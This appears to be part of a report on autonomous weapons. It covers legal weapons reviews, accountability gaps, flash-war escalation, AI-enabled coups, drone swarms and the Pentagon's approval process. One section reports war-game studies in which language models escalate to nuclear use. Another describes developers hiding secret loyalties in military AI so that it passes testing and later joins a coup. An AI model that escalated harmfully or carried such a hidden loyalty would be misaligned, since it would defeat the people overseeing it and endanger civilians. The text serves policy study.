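An order to attack anything in an area, like the one the drones at Chasiv Yar reportedly had, looks like a clear case of an indiscriminate attack. Someone defending the order would reply that the commander had already judged everything there to be military. An example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) supports part of this reply. A soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because of a rustling noise is probably making an indiscriminate attack. But if the soldier hears movement while crossing enemy territory, after intelligence reports of an attack from that woodland, firing is probably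 not indiscriminate, because there is good reason to think a target is there even though the soldier cannot see it.

By the same reasoning, recent and reliable intelligence could justify sending a drone to attack any armoured vehicle along a stretch of front line. It could not justify an order to attack *anything* there, even if every civilian had left, because the wounded and the medics who collect them are also protected, and both are common at the front. Such an order would be harder still to justify in a town, because Article 51 prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets as one when they lie among a concentration of civilians.

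### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

A commander can judge a mission in advance only if she knows where the weapon is likely to fail, and a weapons review is supposed to establish this. Article 36 obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can reject a weapon or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse in rough conditions. Reviewers could approve it with a checklist of the conditions in which commanders may use it.

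Buchan would place a heavy burden on engineers to satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, because good test results may be partly luck if nobody can explain them. If the engineers can't do this, reviewers may have to reject the system or restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under constant human control. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* similarly points out that a review depends on foreseeing a weapon's effects in normal use, while the performance of AI can be unreliable and hard to evaluate.

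A bigger weakness is that most states may not review their weapons at all. Buchan cites a 2019 figure that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. The difference between treaty and custom matters here. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it. Israel praises reviews but does not accept a customary duty to conduct them. The Red Cross derives a duty from the Geneva Conventions' general obligation to ensure respect for humanitarian law. Buchan partly agrees, but thinks this duty applies only shortly before a weapon enters service and covers only humanitarian law, not human rights or environmental law. States also tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular drone passed one.

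Buchan considers the use of AI-enabled swarms a method of warfare that needs its own review. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not methods more generally. An American reviewer might therefore approve each drone without examining the rule the swarm uses to divide targets among its drones, unless that rule counts as part of the weapon system.

### When a controller changes after its review

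At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The obvious remedy is to retrain the software, sometimes within hours, but the lawyers had to ask whether the retrained weapon needed a new legal review. US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

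Buchan thinks only a material change to a weapon requires a new legal review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one, but turning software that guards a state's own computer networks into software that attacks an enemy's would. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. In the US Army, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the earlier legal opinion. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires a new policy review if changes to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures make a weapon substantially different from the one officials approved.

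The tyre update could change who gets hurt, even though the weapon's purpose is still to find tanks. Suppose the retrained network starts to mistake tractors carrying spare tyres for tanks, and the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags rises from 2% to 4%. On a road with 490 civilian vehicles, it would flag about 20 instead of 10. An army that checked only whether the purpose had changed would miss this. Retraining should therefore always lead to new tests, and to a new legal review if the results fall outside the conditions of the old one.

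McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in army units conduct preliminary reviews, or having headquarters review a basic system once and regional commands approve modifications to it. This would save time on paperwork, but not on the thousands of trials needed. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their lawyers in the field have the technical knowledge to review AI. Reviewers could avoid part of the problem by setting a test in advance. For example, a unit might be allowed to use any update that looked for the same types of target and flagged no more than 2% of the vehicles in a large, secret set of civilian footage.

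Such a test would not work for a controller that kept learning in flight, because nobody could repeat the test between attacks.

### The argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who might stand trial when an AI carries out the attack.

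Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they may be unable to predict or control its choices. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it, as an artillery officer does with every shell, but if the machine chooses its own targets, the officer's orders did not determine what it did. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and Sparrow believes that no machine ever will in the relevant way. He concludes that using such a weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

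Sparrow's argument needs a very high degree of autonomy, in machines with something like their own beliefs and desires. He accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict its actions, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. This weaker sense of autonomy fits today's drones much better. The software in Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right, recognised certain kinds of object and attacked one. Even on Sparrow's account, an officer who launches such a drone can fairly answer for what it hits.

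In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller argue that the officer stays responsible even if the machine is far more autonomous. Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot bear full moral responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller reply that when the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, sends abducted children to kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible, along with the adults who help him. They add that handing a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is already negligent.

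Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap in responsibility. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because building it stronger would have been a poor use of money. Similarly, if regulators permit one wrong attack in 1,000 and a drone meets that standard, it will make about ten wrong attacks in 10,000, possibly without anyone being at fault. For Simpson and Müller, the moral question is then whether the standard distributes the risk fairly. This is harder to achieve for a drone than for a bridge, because people who use a bridge benefit from it, while the civilians below a drone usually gain nothing from the attack and have no say in the standard.

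### What criminal law can reach

Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that a war crime requires a person to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. She imagines a naval weapon that patrols a set region and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. If the weapon sinks a cruise ship, and nobody intended or recklessly risked that, she thinks no individual is likely to be criminally liable.

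Recklessness still covers many cases. A commander who has read that the software confuses buses with troop carriers, and sends a drone using it along a bus route anyway, has knowingly taken the risk. But Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably because of learning, misread sensor data or a malfunction. A commander who understood little about the software can also more easily claim that the result was a surprise.

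Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. The modern form of this doctrine goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine would not work for autonomous weapons, because a machine has no mental state and so cannot commit the underlying crime.

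That seems right about the doctrine, but it treats the drone as a subordinate, and a drone is more like a mortar. An officer who launches a drone recklessly can be directly liable. Command responsibility can then apply one level up, to a general who learns of such launches and does nothing. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also uses the chain of command to answer Sparrow. But if responsibility is spread over many people, each may have too small a share to be convicted.

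### Holding the state responsible

A state can be held responsible even if no guilty individual is identified. Under the two conditions Zigane (2026) sets out in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach an international obligation. Armed forces are part of the state, so if Russian troops launched the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, the attack was Russia's act regardless of which target the software selected.

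Attributing an attack to a state is harder when the state has given autonomous drones to an armed group. The International Court of Justice requires effective control, which in practice means the state directed or enforced the violation itself. If software picked the target, the state may not have directed the violation. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of overall control, which a state met if it helped plan and coordinate the group's operations. Zigane thinks the looser test suits AI better, but the Court rejected it for state responsibility in 2007.

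States can also be responsible for knowingly assisting another state's violations. Zigane argues that American aid to Israel meets the conditions for such responsibility. Others dispute this, partly because it is easier to show that aid helped military operations in general than that the donor meant it to help unlawful ones.

The most important rules of humanitarian law are obligations to the whole international community, so any state, not only the victim's, can invoke them. A state might respond to a breach by stopping exports of drone components to the offender or restricting its access to digital services. Zigane finds that governments rarely want to, because of alliances, military ties and the arms trade. There must also have been a breach. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the AI-controlled drone still hit a bus, the state may owe nothing under these rules.

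### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof proposes making states pay for some of the harm without anyone having to prove fault. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people without anyone intending it. Domestic courts responded by developing tort law, which compensates victims even when the wrong is not a crime. Her "war torts" would do the same for victims of serious violations of humanitarian law.

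Liability without fault would also give armies a reason to improve weapons that already meet the legal minimum. Suppose a state has to pay $200,000 for each wrong attack and makes 1,000 attacks a year. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would prevent five wrong attacks and save $1 million a year, so any improvement that cost less would pay for itself within a year. If the state had to pay only when somebody was at fault, it might save nothing. A rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof proposes war torts as a complement to criminal law. In her view, criminal law is suited to prohibiting outrages such as massacres, and tort law to regulating activities that are valuable but inherently dangerous.

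The liability gap is older than autonomous weapons. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof points out that international law makes nobody liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however severe. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war". An army can sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, but the people the weapon hits are in a much weaker legal position. Compensation without fault would also help victims of ordinary bombs, which may be one reason governments resist it. Crootof notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

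### When the nearest operator takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the manufacturer and the institution.

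An operator who approves requests from eight drones, with 7.5 seconds for each, is in this position. The operator formally authorised the strike on the bus, but the decisions that mattered were made by the officer who assigned eight drones to one person and the official who accepted the software's error rate. Keeping a person in the loop may therefore solve Sparrow's problem in name only, and produce the unfairness to that person that he warned about.

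Investigators can avoid this if they have enough evidence. For example, the British inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdown examined the crew's training and equipment as well as their decision to fire.

### Missing video and logs

Small Wars Journal warns that when a drone attacks without a link to its operator, the lack of records makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The missing records affect every way of holding somebody responsible.

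| Route | What somebody has to show | What the missing records could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge against the commander | Intent or recklessness | Earlier mistakes that the commander knew about |
| Command responsibility | That a superior knew or should have known of crimes | A pattern of reckless launches |
| State responsibility | Whose drone it was, and that the attack broke a rule | The drone's origin and what it was aiming at |
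| Payment without fault | Whose drone caused the harm | The drone's origin |
| An operator's defence | That the operator could not have prevented the attack | What was on the screen, and for how long |

Compensation that doesn't depend on proving fault needs the least evidence, but even that is unworkable if nobody can tell whose drone it was. The lack of records also undermines Simpson and Müller's idea of a permitted failure rate. One wrong attack cannot show whether a weapon is meeting a standard of one failure in 1,000 attacks. Regulators would need to know how many attacks there had been and how many had gone wrong.

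Even without a link to the drone in flight, an army can store the order, the permitted types of target, the boundary of the area and a copy of the software before launch. These records would show what people had authorised the drone to attack, but not what it saw.

An army might destroy its launch records or never make them. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar lack of evidence after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and Britain could not prove who had laid them. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible, inferring from circumstantial evidence that it must have known about the mines. The Court allowed more room for inference because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence was. A court could treat missing launch records in a similar way, although the inference in the Albanian case had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

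### Whether existing law is enough

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. After the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Anews reported that governments still disagreed about whether that law is adequate. The Red Cross thinks armies will struggle to comply because they cannot reliably predict or limit what these weapons do. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Human Rights Watch wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any that by their nature operate without meaningful human control.

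Buchan sees more scope in the existing rules. A reviewer who applied his conditions strictly would already bar many learned controllers from towns, and some from the battlefield altogether. McKee and Colclough also accept the substance of the law, and worry mainly that reviews are too slow for a war in which both sides change their software every week. Both positions assume that states review their weapons honestly, which few are known to do.

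Zigane goes much further and writes that current military AI clearly violates humanitarian law. Her main example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Even if those attacks were unlawful, it would not follow that using a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley is unlawful.

A surrendering soldier is probably the best test of the disagreement. A ban on targeting people with such drones would protect him before anyone launched one, but it would also prohibit attacks on occupied trenches that may be lawful today. Existing law lets the commander launch the drone if she reasonably judges that it will attack only lawful targets. If it kills him, someone has to establish what she knew, and he may have been the only witness to the attack.

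## Escalation, and armed force controlled by a few people

Lawyers and courts judge attacks one at a time, but some dangers appear only when many attacks follow one another or when one person can order them all. These dangers would remain even if every drone hit its intended target. Two automated forces might respond to each other so quickly that they start a war neither government wanted. A leader with enough drones might no longer need soldiers, who could refuse to fight.

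### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2.32 pm a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Minis, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. It sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), called a "hot-potato" effect. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. From 2.41 pm the contracts' price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

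Then the exchange's software paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, buyers returned after the pause and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2.51 pm.

Each program followed its owner's rule, and the rules interacted badly, so this could happen without any malfunction. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, warned in a 2018 article for the Washington think tank CNAS that armies could stumble into a "flash war" in much the same way.

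### Two forces and a stray drone

Suppose Red and Blue have border posts 2.4 kilometres apart, a distance that a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers in two minutes. Both armies have set their software to send back two drones for every one that crosses the border, without waiting for approval. If the wind carries one Red drone across, Blue's software sends two drones back, and Red's software responds with four.

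| Minute | Who launches | Drones launched | Total launched in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Red | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Blue | 8 | 14 |
| 6 | Red | 16 | 30 |
| 8 | Blue | 32 | 62 |
| 10 | Red | 64 | 126 |
| 12 | Blue | 128 | 254 |

If the commanders took nine minutes to hear about the stray drone, work out what was happening and order a halt, the two sides would have launched 62 drones. If they took twelve, the total would be 254. Any drones without a radio link would carry on to their targets after the order.

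If each side sends $k$ drones for every one it receives, an exchange that starts with one drone reaches $k^n$ drones at the $n$th reply. The exchange grows if $k$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When the two sides follow different rules, the outcome depends on the product of their ratios. If the other side sends two drones for every one it receives, Red could make the exchange die out by sending only two for every five, since $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. But armies have good reason to keep their rules secret, so neither side could check the product in advance.

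Answering a raid with an equal number of drones can also lead to escalation. Suppose sensors on both sides register debris as drones and count five drones for every four that arrive. Each reply is then 1.25 times as large as the last, so a raid of eight drones grows to about 75 by the tenth reply, even though both armies believe they are matching the other's numbers.

A limit could stop the exchange early. If each side's software may send no more than ten drones in total across the border without a person's approval, Blue sends two and then eight, Red sends four and then six, and the exchange ends after 20 drones. Even if only Blue has the limit, Blue receives 20 drones in the first 12 minutes instead of 84.

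The limit works because Red is only reacting. If Red were invading, the limit would leave Blue waiting for permission in the middle of an attack, and Blue's commander might not be able to tell in time whether Red was invading or reacting. Blue could reduce the problem by exempting interceptors that stay on its own side of the border, which would protect its post without triggering a response from Red's software.

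### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Drones take time to reach their targets, whereas trades are almost instant. If the two posts were 50 kilometres apart, each flight would last about 42 minutes, and the commanders could call a halt before the first reply landed. Armies also run out of drones. With 100 on each side, Blue would have only 58 left for its fourth launch, instead of the 128 it needed under its rule. Scharre seems to accept this limit. According to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, logistics constrain physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. The flash crash is therefore a much better comparison for attacks on computer networks, and for forces that face each other at close range, than for two distant countries.

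In other ways, escalation in war is harder to stop or reverse than a market crash. The exchange could halt all trading in E-Minis at once, but nobody has that authority over two armies. Exchanges also cancelled some of that afternoon's most extreme trades (the American stock-market regulator's preliminary findings list "broken trades"; SEC, 2010), but nobody can undo a death. Low prices attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas destroying a country's border post gives it a reason to retaliate.

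The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armies should copy the circuit breakers that stock markets introduced after the crash, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too far. Each army would have to install its own and believe that it could safely pause. But Small Wars Journal argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. An army that expects to lose by waiting will probably set the threshold for a pause too high to do much good.

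### War games with human players

Nobody has seen two automated forces escalate a real war, so most of the evidence comes from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, reports an early one in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players could choose how much autonomy to give the systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

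The players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This works like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. The threat is more convincing because the driver can no longer back down, but if both drivers do it, they crash. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the other side's signals, particularly signals that it wants to de-escalate.

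RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can show only that people find such a spiral plausible, not how likely one is. The players' choices mattered as much as the machines' speed, because the players decided when to hand over control.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent studies have replaced the human players with large language models, which choose moves from a list or write their own. The studies are relevant because armies are starting to use such models to analyse crises and propose responses, and a commander with a few minutes to decide may rely on them heavily. These models do not fly drones, so the results do not apply directly to the small policies and trackers on board.

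*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have newer versions. Each model led a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 64% to 86% of a model's games, depending on the model.

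Payne also built in accidents. Occasionally the simulator replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model's side about the change. The opponent saw just the action, much as Blue saw only a drone crossing its border. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks came from accidents that raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

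GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. But a conflict between two automated forces would also impose deadlines, and a model that seems restrained in a slow exercise might give very different advice in a fast crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used single questions instead of playing out a crisis. The researchers started with 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and made 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

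In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. The Chinese model GLM had the highest rate, and nearly all of its nuclear recommendations were threats. These rates are not comparable with Payne's far higher ones, which cover whole games, because a model has many chances to threaten or use nuclear weapons during a game.

The inconsistency is probably more worrying for a commander. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation and couldn't know that asking again might produce a different one. Seven of the eight models were also most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their study design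 can't show whether they are.

Other researchers doubt that the models themselves cause escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

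They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so the goal may not be the whole explanation. They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but Payne's 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Still, their suggestion is easy to test, and they estimate that a few hundred runs of one model would be enough.

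Instructions can also make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated an earlier war game in which eight simulated countries interact for 14 days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the standard instructions, the average score was 6.37. When they asked the model to write some thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average fell 57%, to 2.76, and the model no longer took any nuclear actions. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%.

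Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from ten runs per version with one small model. The game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. And if fewer than 50 words can make a model escalate less, a similarly short text can presumably have the opposite effect.

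Together, the studies suggest that escalation depends heavily on the goals, deadlines and instructions that people give the models. This gives governments some control over escalation if they choose those inputs carefully. But an army cannot test a model once and assume that it will stay cautious in a different crisis.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Drones may also make crises easier to contain. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone in its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses the two cases to introduce the theory that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft, because the loss is smaller and makes them less angry.

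He tested it in war games with national security professionals, who had to respond after an enemy shot down an American aircraft. He chose at random whether the aircraft had a crew and kept the rest of the scenario the same. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, and no team that lost a drone did. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the theory.

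This is better evidence than the pair of incidents over Turkey, since only the crew differed. But it covers only the reaction of the side that loses the drone. If a drone blows up a barracks, the dead soldiers' government has no obvious reason to be less angry than if a jet had done it. The restraint also came from people, who could see that nobody had died. The software at Red and Blue's border posts counts drones, so it wouldn't escalate out of anger, but it also wouldn't hold back because nobody had died.

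Drones can also make confrontations more frequent. Lin-Greenberg himself expects leaders to send drones on missions they would think too risky for a crew. Suppose a state flies ten crewed missions a year along a rival's border, each with a 1% chance of setting off a serious crisis. If drones cut that chance to 0.25% but the state flies 60 missions a year, the expected number of crises rises from 0.1 to 0.15 a year. Drones would lower that number only if the state flew fewer than 40 missions a year.

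Drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to a 2025 book cited in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. These extra steps give governments more ways to respond without going to war, as long as a person has time to choose one.

### An army that does not need persuading

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the units assigned to the attack would not go ahead, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders who want to use an army against their own country have always needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some of those people may refuse, warn the victims or change sides.

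Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. The simplest way to stage a coup would be for a head of government or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Developers could also hide a loyalty to themselves in the software, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to an AI that was better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

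A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing or blocking it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

With ten people it is 90%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so refusals tend to come in groups, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who might refuse first.

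Drones have not yet cut the number of people needed that far. Keeping 100 small drones over a capital would take 4,800 flights a day if each drone could fly for half an hour. At five minutes per flight to change the battery and check the aircraft, that is 400 hours of work a day, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. The chance that none of the 50 exposes the plot is about 61%. The plotters would also need people to repair the drones, deliver parts and guard the launch sites.

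These people are a weaker safeguard than soldiers, though. A soldier ordered to shoot at a crowd can see the crowd, but someone changing batteries in a warehouse may not know where the drones are going. Machines could also eventually take over that job.

After a coup, the new rulers also have to get officials to follow instructions, banks to open and power stations to keep running. Drones can frighten people into doing this work but can't replace them. Davidson and his co-authors expect more capable AI to do much of it, so their argument is strongest for a future state that has automated its ministries as well as its army. Other military units may also stay loyal to the old government and have their own jammers and drones.

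A government may automate its army just to make it fight better. The Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese military planners see swarms partly as an answer to doubts about the competence of soldiers and commanders who have not fought a war since the late 1970s. A government that replaced soldiers for this reason would also remove people who could refuse an order, even if it did not intend to.

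Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Audits would be difficult, because a drone that responded to one secret command could pass thousands of ordinary trials. Using several suppliers would help against a dishonest developer, but drones in a swarm need common software to divide their work, and whoever controls that software controls all of them. A more direct safeguard would be to require separate approvals from people who do not answer to the same boss before a large force can launch.

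No known coup has used autonomous drones, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on a forecast of how many people armies will still need. The historical evidence is solid, but the forecast is uncertain. A government would still have to act on the forecast early, because a leader who already commanded a loyal automated army would have little reason to accept new limits.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

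In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who created it, wanted to show that any autonomous weapon can become a weapon of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch any number of them. Attacking more targets at once with ordinary drones requires more pilots, but with autonomous drones the limit is how many the attacker can buy and launch.

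Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, examines this claim for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies. The term itself is slippery, and he cites a study that found 20 definitions within the American government alone. He therefore asks what sets nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from others, and compares swarms on each point:

| What sets such weapons apart | Do swarms share it? |
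|---|---|
| They can kill very large numbers of people | Yes, if the swarm is big enough |
| They cannot reliably spare civilians | Only armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves |
| They harm in unusual ways, such as disease or radiation | No, they use ordinary bombs and bullets |

Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, but that swarms under human control should not. If governments agreed, the treaties that ban such weapons from orbit and the seabed would also apply to the autonomous swarms.

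The first row of the table is the weakest part of Kallenborn's case. Any weapon can kill many people if somebody uses enough of it, but ten thousand artillery shells are not usually called a weapon of mass destruction. Swarms might be different because a few people could launch them all at once. His answer in the second row may change. He wrote in 2020 that software could not yet tell soldiers from civilians in general. Recognition has improved since then, but surrender and injury remain very hard for a machine to judge, and a government that wanted to kill civilians would not want its software to spare them. Kallenborn particularly worries that such a government could use swarms for genocide.

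He is much less impressed with swarms as a deterrent, because a threat has to be reliable and defenders can stop drones in many ways, including guns, nets, jamming and high-powered microwaves. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. If defenders stop 95% of a thousand drones, the 50 that get through could be a disaster for a crowd but would not destroy a country, whereas one nuclear missile that gets through can destroy a city.

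That count does not measure how well the systems work. Jamming the control signal is one of the cheaper defences, but it has no effect on a drone that has no radio link. The autonomy that lets a few people launch many drones therefore also protects those drones from jamming. Defences also tend to surround bases, ships and palaces, while civilians have almost none, so a swarm that works poorly against an army could still do terrible harm to a town.

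Choussat (2026) thinks few barriers remain, and argues that a drone meant to terrorise civilians can be much less sophisticated than one meant to pick out well-protected military targets. He has a point about the software, because an attacker who does not care who dies can ignore most of the recognition errors that trouble an army. But killing on the scale of a nuclear weapon would also take huge numbers of drones and explosives, and people to assemble, store and launch them. Any of those people could reveal the plan, and an intelligence service could notice the purchases.

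When he wrote, Kallenborn knew of no attack by a true swarm on soldiers or civilians. The small groups of drones reported in combat since then have caused nothing close to mass destruction.

### What armed groups can get hold of

Armed groups have used simpler drones for years. Kallenborn notes that the Islamic State group carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul in Iraq. In January 2018, 13 drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had destroyed or disabled them all without any injuries. The Free Alawite Movement, which claimed responsibility, said it had destroyed a launcher for an advanced air-defence missile. Kallenborn could not find independent confirmation.

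In the most damaging of these early attacks, in September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais, cutting the country's oil output by half. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the drones were probably not fully autonomous, because they did not communicate with each other to choose targets.

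None of these attacks used a swarm in the strict sense. Oil facilities and air bases don't move, so an attacker can give each drone a fixed destination before launch. An armed group would gain more from autonomy if it wanted to attack moving targets or had to operate under heavy jamming.

Making drones coordinate is harder than acquiring them. In 2020 Kallenborn found software on sale for controlling many drones at once, but none that let them adjust to one another as a swarm does. He expected armed groups to find this harder than states would. Target recognition, at least, has become easier since then because it can now run on hobbyist hardware like Scaleout's. But a working swarm still needs reliable communication, testing and people who can fix it, all of which are hard for a group in hiding to arrange.

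One commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* expects terrorists to buy autonomous drones in bulk once factories mass-produce them, just as they now smuggle guns and ammunition. Another doubts that killer swarms will ever be an ordinary product. The history of other weapons suggests that a state might also supply the drones to an armed group. The group would not have to develop the software or find its own engineers, and the state could deny having chosen any of the targets.

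## What governments and companies allow

The rules governments write for their own forces and what companies agree to supply both help determine whether anyone builds or sells drones that pick their own targets. The United States has the most detailed public rules. Its Directive 3000.09 sets out who must approve a weapon and what testing must come first.

### How the Pentagon approves a weapon

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches a valley for one model of enemy tank and attacks any it finds. Under the 2023 text from the US Department of Defense, the process would go roughly like this:

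1. The army works out whether the drone falls under an exemption. If it does, the army records the reason and follows the ordinary procurement rules.
2. If it doesn't, three people have to approve the project before formal development, which starts after the preliminary design review. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
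3. Testers run the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
4. Before troops receive the drone, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman decide again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They need the test results, a full legal review, training for operators, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.
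5. Once the drone is in service, the army monitors it and tests later software changes. A change that goes well beyond what the officials approved sends it back to them.

A drone that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must break off or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut its link to the operator, it must break off.

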